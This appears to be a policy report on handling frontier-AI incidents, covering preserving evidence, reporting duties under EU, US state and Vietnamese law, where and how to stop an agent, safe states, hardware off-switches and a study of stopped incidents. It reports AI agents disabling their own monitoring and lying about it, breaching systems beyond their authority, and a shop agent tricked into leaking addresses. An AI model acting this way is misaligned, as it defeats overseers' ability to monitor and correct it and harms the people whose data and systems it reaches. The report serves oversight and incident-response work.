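Staff who suspect an incident will want to repair the agent, but a repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes spending the first six hours securing logs, model versions and the full sequence of prompts and outputs, before anyone settles on an explanation. The proposal is an early draft open to criticism, but its reasoning is sound, because the company that holds the evidence also has the strongest commercial reasons to reach a convenient conclusion quickly.

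For the shop's leak, an investigator would need at least the following:

- **Model version and settings.** The AI company may update the model without changing its name, and then nobody can test the version that failed.
- **Everything the model received.** This includes the shop's own instructions and any document or email the agent read, since the attack may have been in one of those and not in the customer's message.
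- **The raw answers.** Running the chat again may produce different ones.
- **Tool calls and their results.** The agent may have fetched 300 customer records and displayed three.
- **Permissions at the time.** These set an upper limit on what the agent could have leaked.
- **A dated record of changes.** A new filter or a wider database login from the week before may be the cause.

Sidhu and colleagues' guidelines call for much the same data, stored so that any tampering can be detected. They also acknowledge a conflict with privacy. A complete log of the shop's chats contains the same addresses that the agent leaked, so the log needs protection too.

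Deciding how long to keep logs is hard for the same reason. In the Medicare case described below, the Australian government heard of the incident three months later. A company that deletes its chats after 30 days would have nothing left to examine by then. The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of large models, signatories should keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

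Under the AI Act, a developer must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The shop or the AI company can still take the agent offline, but the rule means that engineers should save a copy of the faulty system before they experiment with repairs.

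### Which laws require a report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and Vietnam now have laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the main duties. It includes two EU laws that are not specific to AI, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because an AI incident can easily trigger them.

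| Law and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Developer of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for most systems built on the developer's own general-purpose model | Set by national law; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is in charge |
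| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
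| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notice of a severe incident | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
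| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer of a frontier model | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | The same four incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
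| Vietnam's AI law (since March 2026) | Developers and providers; deployers and users must also record and notify | Serious incident | Promptly, with details left to government rules | The competent state authority | Administrative or criminal liability under general rules |
| GDPR (since 2018) | Organisation that decides how the personal data are used | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data-protection authority | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

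Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

In July 2026 the EU delayed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amending text, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, delays the sections that define high-risk systems and set their developers' main obligations. Article 73, the duty to report incidents, is in a different part of the Act and keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. That duty is therefore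 formally in force, but it seems to bind nobody until the definition of a high-risk system applies. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The European Commission has also been slow to issue guidance on Article 73. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft eight weeks after that date (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

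Once Article 73 applies in practice, a developer's 15-day reporting deadline will run from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the deployer's support team recognises a serious incident and takes ten days to tell the developer, the developer may have only five days left to report it. Their contract should therefore set a time limit for the deployer to tell the developer about serious incidents, ideally in hours.

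The forms are also inconsistent. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft template includes a question about when an incident ended but doesn't define the end, which could be when the harm stopped or when the developer fixed the system. Its questions about who was affected focus on users, while the OECD's framework covers a wider range of people. This matters in the shop example because the customer whose address leaked may never have used the chat.

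### One leak, several deadlines

Suppose the shop is based in Germany and also sells to customers in California, New York and Vietnam. On Monday, 7 December 2026, a stranger uses a script to run the trick. At 11:00 a customer in Munich complains that someone has quoted her order history to her. At 14:00 the shop's staff confirm from the logs that the agent has been giving out addresses. They tell the AI company at 10:00 on Tuesday.

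Under the GDPR, the shop probably becomes "aware" of the breach at 14:00 on Monday, when it is reasonably certain of it, rather than at 11:00, when it has only a complaint. It has until 14:00 on Thursday to notify the data-protection authority. This is the only report almost certainly due by Friday.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds two more deadlines if the agent is part of a product such as the shop's mobile app. The early warning would be due at 14:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notice at 14:00 on Thursday. An agent that customers reach only through a website is generally a service and falls outside the Act, so the same leak there might not require a 24-hour warning.

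Vietnam's law requires prompt notice of serious incidents. The shop's lawyers would have to judge whether an incident involving a few hundred addresses is serious, and a cautious shop would notify the authority that week.

The AI company learns of the leak on Tuesday. If the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, the company has five days to report it. The leak probably doesn't count, since nobody broke into the model or stole it. Article 73 does not apply, because a customer-service agent for a shop is not a high-risk system even under the rules that start in 2027. California's SB 53 does not apply either, because the leak fits none of its four categories, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

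So the shop has one to four reports to make by Friday, while the AI company most likely has none, even though only it can change the model. The AI laws add very little here because they focus on catastrophes and leave ordinary leaks to privacy and product-security law. That division is reasonable, but it means that the authority that receives a report of the leak may know little about language models, and that nobody is required to tell the AI company's other customers.

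Suppose instead that the AI company discovers on that Monday that its model has deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The company must report this to California by 22 December, and the shop has nothing to report. If the company made and confirmed a similar discovery on a Monday in 2027, it would have to report it to New York by that Thursday. In the EU, the deception might not start any deadline, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

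### What companies reported in 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public typically learned of them months later.

One of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that learns of a breach after three months can't warn the people affected in time or check whether anyone else has used the same route. Data-breach laws fit such cases poorly because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the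 breach, and that organisation may not know that anyone got in.

Probably none of the AI laws in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Reports under SB 53 go to a Californian agency, and those under the EU rules go to European ones. A breach with minor effects would also fall below most of the laws' reporting thresholds.

On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The cases come close to California's fourth category, deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring, but they are reportable only if they also show a materially increased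 risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, when it may not understand what its agent was doing.

Reporting under the EU rules has been uneven. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this disclosure but may not cover similar incidents in the future. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after a library of code packages. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting.

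TNW identifies two gaps that help explain the difference. When a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm, as on the wiki, it is unclear whether any deadline applies. And Article 55 covers models on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one it had never released. The second gap looks more serious, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. In the United States, Arnold and Llerena (2026) drew on the same intrusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

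The AI Office has had to request much of the information it has. It sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), information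 that a working reporting system should already have provided.

### Speed, completeness and secrecy

A short deadline forces a company to report before it understands the incident. On Monday afternoon the shop knows that addresses have leaked, but not how many, for how long or why. Its first guess may well be wrong. OpenAI's initial account of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, described a single system that strayed from its task, but later investigations found that hundreds of agents were involved. A short deadline also takes time from the people trying to stop the leak.

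Most of these drawbacks disappear if the first report can be brief and incomplete. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, and the GDPR lets a company supply information in phases. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which the reporter marks the main dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, with a shared case number that links the first report to later ones. Xiyue also proposes that the company separate what it observed from what it infers, and rank the competing explanations. In a two-sentence first notice, the shop could report that the agent has disclosed at least three customers' addresses, that the cause is unknown, and that the shop cut the agent's database access at 14:20. That takes ten minutes to write, so a deadline of 72 or even 24 hours seems reasonable for the first notice, while the company should have weeks to complete a causal analysis.

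The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the RAISE Act, her office said the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, which gives the company some reason to put off deciding. Article 73 handles this better by requiring a report as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, with an outer limit that runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Neither rule helps if the company hasn't noticed the incident. If OpenAI did not understand until late summer what its agent had done in June, a 72-hour rule would barely have shortened Australia's wait.

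Choosing between confidential and public reports involves a similar trade-off. Companies are likely to be franker with an authority that keeps their reports private, and a published account of an attack can help others repeat it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which also reduces the legal risk of reporting.

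But nobody outside the authority can tell whether a confidential reporting system works. The public knows that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems only because a journalist asked. The 19 cases OpenAI published voluntarily gave researchers and other developers far more detail than an annual summary would, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, and outsiders can't tell how many it left out.

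Xiyue suggests sharing information according to who needs it. The public would learn that there is an investigation, whether access to the system is paused and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would see the evidence, and only people working on a remedy would get the details of an exploit. A fixed date for publishing a fuller account, as in coordinated disclosure, would stop the secrecy from becoming permanent.

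Even this scheme leaves out the organisation whose system the agent entered. Neither SB 53 nor the reporting articles of the EU AI Act requires a developer to tell that organisation anything. A duty to warn it within a day or two would be easy to meet and would reveal few secrets, since the victim's logs already contain much of the evidence. In a case like the Medicare breach, such a warning would probably do more good than a faster report to a regulator in another country.

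## What an emergency stop can turn off

Reporting the leak doesn't stop the shop's agent from giving out more addresses. Somebody has to interrupt the agent, and it isn't obvious what they should switch off. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI explains that one big switch stops all the machines in a factory, but he considers such a switch for AI more an aspiration than a reality. The shop, the AI company and a cloud company each control some of the equipment the agent depends on, and none of them can stop all of it.

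### Six places to interrupt an agent

The agent has two main parts, a model that only produces text and a program. When the model produces a request to refund €80, the program reads it and calls the payment company with the shop's login. Perez points out that the program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures such as revoking the login will stop it, whatever the model produces.

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt such a system. The table applies them to the shop. The speeds are rough estimates of how long each interruption takes to work once the owner decides to use it, assuming the owner has prepared.

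| Site | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it disables | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | Seconds | Nothing, if the developer blocks only the shop's account | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The deployer, or the firm behind the tool | Seconds to minutes, though an open session may outlast a cancelled login | Other programs that share the login | The agent, which may retry or find another route |
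| The server running the agent program | The deployer or its cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on that server | The model, and jobs that other services have already accepted |
| The servers running the model | The developer or its cloud company | Minutes, or longer across several data centres | Every product that relies on those servers | The agent program, with tool calls under way |
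| The chips | The cloud company or data-centre owner; chip makers and regulators only if chips gain a remote switch | Minutes to disconnect them | All other work on those chips | Copies of the model on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Seconds, if backup power goes off too | Everything on that supply, AI or not | Everything elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt logs |

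The best first step for the shop's leak is probably to revoke the agent's database login. The shop can do this itself, it takes effect quickly, and the agent can keep answering questions about opening hours. Revoking the login may not be enough, because the agent might find the same addresses in old order emails. The shop would then have to stop the program as well. Many hosting systems automatically restart a stopped program, so the staff also need to switch off the restart.

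None of the six measures stops work that the agent has delegated to other agents. If it has asked a courier's agent to redirect forty parcels, that agent will carry on redirecting them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for systems that track every sub-process an agent starts or delegates, so that an overseer can stop them too. The list of sites is also incomplete. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Perez notes, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which was a seventh place to interrupt them.

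A stop command also needs a check on who sent it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system separate from the agent should therefore verify and carry out the stop, and the agent should not be able to judge the command or disable that system. This separation matters more as agents become more capable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building emergency stops, but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

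### From one user to a whole data centre

At each site, an intervention can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, give the example of a network, where an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. O'Brien and colleagues list about twenty restrictions that a developer can combine. Ordered roughly from narrow to total, the main options for the shop and its suppliers are:

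- Block a user. The shop closes the stranger's account, which costs other customers nothing. The stranger can open another.
- Limit the rate of requests. If each account can trigger only three order lookups an hour, the trick still works, but a script can't collect hundreds of addresses in an afternoon.
- Remove a tool or credential. Without the database login, the agent can't look up orders for anyone.
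- Disable a feature or reduce the agent's autonomy. The agent could draft refunds for a person to approve, or lose the ability to read uploaded documents.
- Withdraw the model. This stops every product built on it. The developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it can't tell whether they share the flaw.
- Shut down a data centre. This also stops any hospital records or payroll systems in the same building.

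*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends separating AI chips from important non-AI computing for that last reason. A data centre can also unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors can confirm this with cameras or, in some cases, from the building's power use.

A company can restrict one group of users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, a developer that can't distinguish the shop's traffic from that of thirty other shops can't block the shop alone. Much of the precision of an emergency stop therefore comes from routine work done beforehand, such as giving each customer, agent and tool its own credentials.

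Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should ask where the incident originates, which least disruptive measure would halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Stops outside the model tend to be easier to verify. Staff can check that a database login no longer works by trying it once, but they would have to repeat the trick that caused an intermittent leak well over a hundred times to check that a new instruction has stopped it.

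The least disruptive measure that works is sometimes a broad one. If an agent has left its test environment and nobody knows where it is running, blocking one account is pointless. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a case to need a combination of broader stops, with more coordination between those who control them.

### Why an abrupt stop can cause harm

Perez compares AI agents with three older technologies, the simplest of which is an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping is generally safe. But an emergency stop can throw riders off balance, so some escalators have a separate "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts.

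Suddenly stopping a process plant, such as a refinery, can cause an accident by releasing heat, pressure or reactive chemicals that the running process keeps under control. Trained operators and automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a set order. The standard for electrical machinery also distinguishes between a stop that cuts the power immediately and one that brings the machine to rest before cutting it.

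On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line. Pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations a modern train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm at Holland Park station and saw little response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. People who trigger a stop need to know that it has registered, or they may try something more dangerous. For example, a support worker who presses "pause" and sees the AI agent still typing might take the shop's whole website offline.

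An agent can be difficult to stop safely because it may be halfway through a task whose steps have to finish in a particular order, and other systems may be waiting for its answer. If its actions are causing the harm, it is usually right to stop it immediately, because each further action adds to the damage. If the agent is only under suspicion, letting it finish its current task under supervision and then giving it no new ones will often do less harm.

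A stopped system can also become dangerous later. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The shop could make a similar, less serious mistake. If the model behind its chat agent also screens refund claims for fraud, withdrawing the model stops the leak but also lets fraudulent claims through.

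### A safe state for a half-finished task

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act doesn't define the term. For an agent, a workable definition has four conditions:

- The agent can't start anything new, including scheduled jobs and tasks it has delegated.
- Staff know which actions finished, and a named person is dealing with each one that did not.
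- Nothing the agent has left behind will cause further harm if it stays that way for several days.
- The logs and a copy of the agent's state survive.

Suppose the shop halts its agent during a refund. The agent has told the payment company to send €80 but has not yet received confirmation or updated the order. The shop's database shows no refund, although the money may have been sent. If the staff restart the agent without checking, it may pay again. To reach a safe state, they lock the order, ask the payment company whether the payment went through, and either record the payment or cancel it. This is much easier if the agent gives every payment a unique reference and the payment company refuses to pay the same reference twice.

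A database change can be simpler, because databases can treat a group of changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops before the transaction is complete, the old data remain. But if the agent is changing 400 prices one by one and stops after 250, the shop has 250 new prices and 150 old ones. Each price is valid, but the list as a whole is wrong. The shop could restore the 250 old prices from a backup, or suspend sales of the affected products until someone completes the change.

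*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the general procedure for reversing a half-finished task. The system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint. For each action with outside effects that the agent has taken since then, the system also carries out an opposite action if one exists. The paper calls this rollback, but it rewinds a task and doesn't replace the model with an earlier version.

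Some actions can't be fully reversed. The shop can reopen an order that the agent marked as refunded, and it can ask for the €80 back, but the customer may refuse. It can't unsend an email containing somebody's address. Perez therefore suggests a legally required delay before certain actions become final. Payments would wait before settling, deletions would stay recoverable and messages would sit in a queue. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where delay would itself be dangerous.

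### Where the hours go

Suppose the shop's agent takes 150 actions an hour and begins to malfunction at midnight. The shop needs six hours to detect the problem, two to decide to stop the agent and half an hour to carry out the stop. The agent takes 150 × (6 + 2 + 0.5) = 1,275 actions before it halts. It takes 900 of these before anyone knows of the problem, 300 while staff decide what to do, and 75 while they carry out the stop.

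| What the shop improves | Actions before the agent halts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,275 |
| Execution is instant | 1,200 |
| The decision is instant | 975 |
| Detection takes three hours | 825 |
| Detection takes one hour | 525 |
| On detection, the shop limits the agent to 30 actions an hour | 975 |
| Detection takes one hour and the limit then applies | 225 |

Shortening detection would help most, because an hour saved at any stage prevents 150 actions and detection has the most hours to save. A kill switch that took effect the moment someone pressed it would prevent only 6% of the actions. The proportions would differ for a company with good monitoring and a slow committee, so each deployer should measure its own delays in a drill.

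The rate limit prevents as many actions as an instant decision would, and it is much easier to achieve. Few companies will let a night-shift worker withdraw a product on one alert, but many could let that worker, or an automatic rule, slow it down. A false alarm then makes some customers wait longer, so companies can reasonably act on weaker evidence and detect problems earlier.

Some stops have to be automatic. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes 150 actions an hour, 3.7 steps take about 90 seconds, which is too little time to call a manager. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers when failures happen quickly and the threshold is clear, and manual triggers for problems nobody anticipated.

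The calculation assumes a constant pace. If the agent started copies of itself and the pace doubled every two hours, the agents would take about 7,800 actions in 8.5 hours, and cutting detection time to three hours would reduce that to about 2,500. The calculation also assumes that no action can be reversed. A 24-hour hold on refunds would leave every refund from that night reversible, and most customers would hardly notice the wait, but the hold would not help with the leaked addresses.

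### What a developer cannot stop

A developer that controls the servers running its model can stop the model easily. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation tells Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible, and defenders can isolate a system only if they know where it is running.

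Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are the clearest example of what an emergency stop can't turn off. The developer can remove the download page, but it can't recall the copies, and their users can strip out the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If so, a developer that withdraws a closed model because of a dangerous ability may gain only that much time before others can download a model with the same ability. Stolen weights pose the same problem. Copies given to business partners pose it to a lesser degree, because the developer can recall them, though only by contract.

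A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls the model, the program and the tools, so it can halt its own agent more completely than a company that rents a model. Open-weight models are harder to stop when the people running them don't want to stop. Cloud companies can suspend those users' accounts, a measure that Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes as already in wide use. But a determined user can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and cloud companies have no control over chips that users own.

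Vermeer has also explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system. The idea is highly speculative, and these agents would also need an emergency stop.

### Off-switches in the chips

Several researchers want to build the stop into the chips, where it would work no matter who owns them or which model they run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives one of the most detailed designs. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential function, such as an addition circuit. A block works as follows:

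1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and its function doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves further use, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

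The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A shutdown command would be unreliable because the owner could block it, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also argues.

The design seems to need little chip area. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. To unlock a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

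But such a switch would be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt every chip. If the authority refuses renewal just after issuing a three-day licence, the shop's agent could take another 10,800 actions before its chips stop. Nitzberg proposes a keep-alive signal every minute, which would be far quicker, but a brief network fault could then shut down a data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a possible compromise, in which unlicensed chips can still perform a basic set of safe actions. Any of these switches would be much too blunt for an incident like the shop's. Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

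The authority's keys would also be a tempting target. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes storing backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

Ansari considers embedded off-switches plausible, but no working prototype exists yet. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Existing chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime. He thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many governments would refuse to rely on chips that a foreign authority could turn off. Hardware switches might eventually help to enforce an international agreement or limit the use of stolen chips,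 but a company cannot use them to handle an incident this year.

### Customers who depend on the model

The longer a model stays in use, the more disruption a stop causes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. A model that has been on the market for a year may be part of thousands of products, some of which may help run hospitals or power grids. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one.

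O'Brien and colleagues describe four fallbacks and recommend writing them into contracts, along with the developer's right to impose restrictions. The developer can keep the model available to a short list of approved customers, or move customers to an earlier model. The customer can switch to ordinary software, or have people do the work.

Each fallback fails in some circumstances. Limiting access to approved users works when the danger comes from unknown users, but not when the model itself is misbehaving or attackers can take over approved accounts. An earlier model may share the flaw. A competitor's model may too, because many tricks work on several models, but it does protect the customer if one developer's service goes down. Ordinary software can track a parcel but can't settle a complaint.

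People are the most flexible fallback, but there are rarely enough of them. If the shop's agent handles 20,000 chats a day and one employee can manage 80, the shop would need 250 employees on the day of the stop. It therefore has to decide in advance which services to drop. It might offer parcel tracking on a plain web page, accept refund requests through a form and answer them within a week, and keep its staff for urgent cases. Perez proposes a legal duty along these lines for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have to restore only a defined minimum of service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping the water running.

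The fallback may also have to last for weeks. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, it did not restore the model worldwide until 1 July. A shop can ask its staff to work overtime for two days, but is unlikely to be able to do so for nearly three weeks, so it needs a second plan for a long stop, probably with another supplier. It should test both plans by switching off the agent for a few hours on a quiet day. The test would also show whether the people on shift know how to switch it off.

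## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and why stops fail

A drill shows whether the shop's staff can switch off the agent, but not whether anyone would do it in a real incident. Perez appears to have done the first systematic study of how often people stop harmful AI systems. He examined 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that nothing stopped the system in about four out of five. That figure depends a good deal on what he counts as a stop and on which incidents reach a public database.

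### What stopped the systems

Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which had 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400 from the database's summaries and up to eight news reports per incident. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their codes differed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

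In 972 of these, or 80%, there was no stop. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

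The last row is closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch, and it is the smallest. Most stops came from institutions. For example, California's vehicle regulator suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

A case can count as "no stop" even if the system was withdrawn soon afterwards, because Perez's rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop". Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, does count as a stop. Perez's descriptions don't make clear why the two cases are treated differently, so the 80% probably includes some systems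 that their owners withdrew fairly quickly.

### Missing authority or missing technology

The models also sorted the incidents into four groups by whether a stop was feasible: someone used an available stop, a stop was available but nobody used it, a stop was possible but absent, or no stop was feasible even in principle. No incident fell into the last group, but the third includes incidents where a stop would have needed technology nobody had built. For example, Perez classes a stop as possible but absent in a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky.

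In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez attributes 506 of these to a legal or institutional gap, meaning that a way to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make others use it, and the other 126 to missing technology. His main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but according to Perez no institution existed to review or suspend it. This example is debatable, since Wisconsin's highest court considered COMPAS and allowed its use with some cautions. One could equally say that a stop was available and the court declined to use it. The two models classified 273 of the 972 cases differently on whether a stop was available or absent.

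The balance is different for systems that act on their own. Perez's agentic category includes robotaxis and patrol robots as well as software agents. The table's figures for stops and unused stops are calculated from his published percentages and totals.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic tools | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
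| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez stresses that when agentic systems had no stop, the reason was usually missing technology (30 cases against 5). The gaps for physical harm were also mostly technical, with only 20% legal, compared with 83% to 92% for informational, societal and economic harm. But the table also suggests that the most common problem with agentic systems was that nobody used an existing stop. The figure for these unused stops, 47, may be somewhat too high because Perez put disputed cases in that column by default.

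Agentic systems were also stopped more often than non-agentic tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The figures are weak evidence about the shop's agent, because only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

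### How far the figures can be trusted

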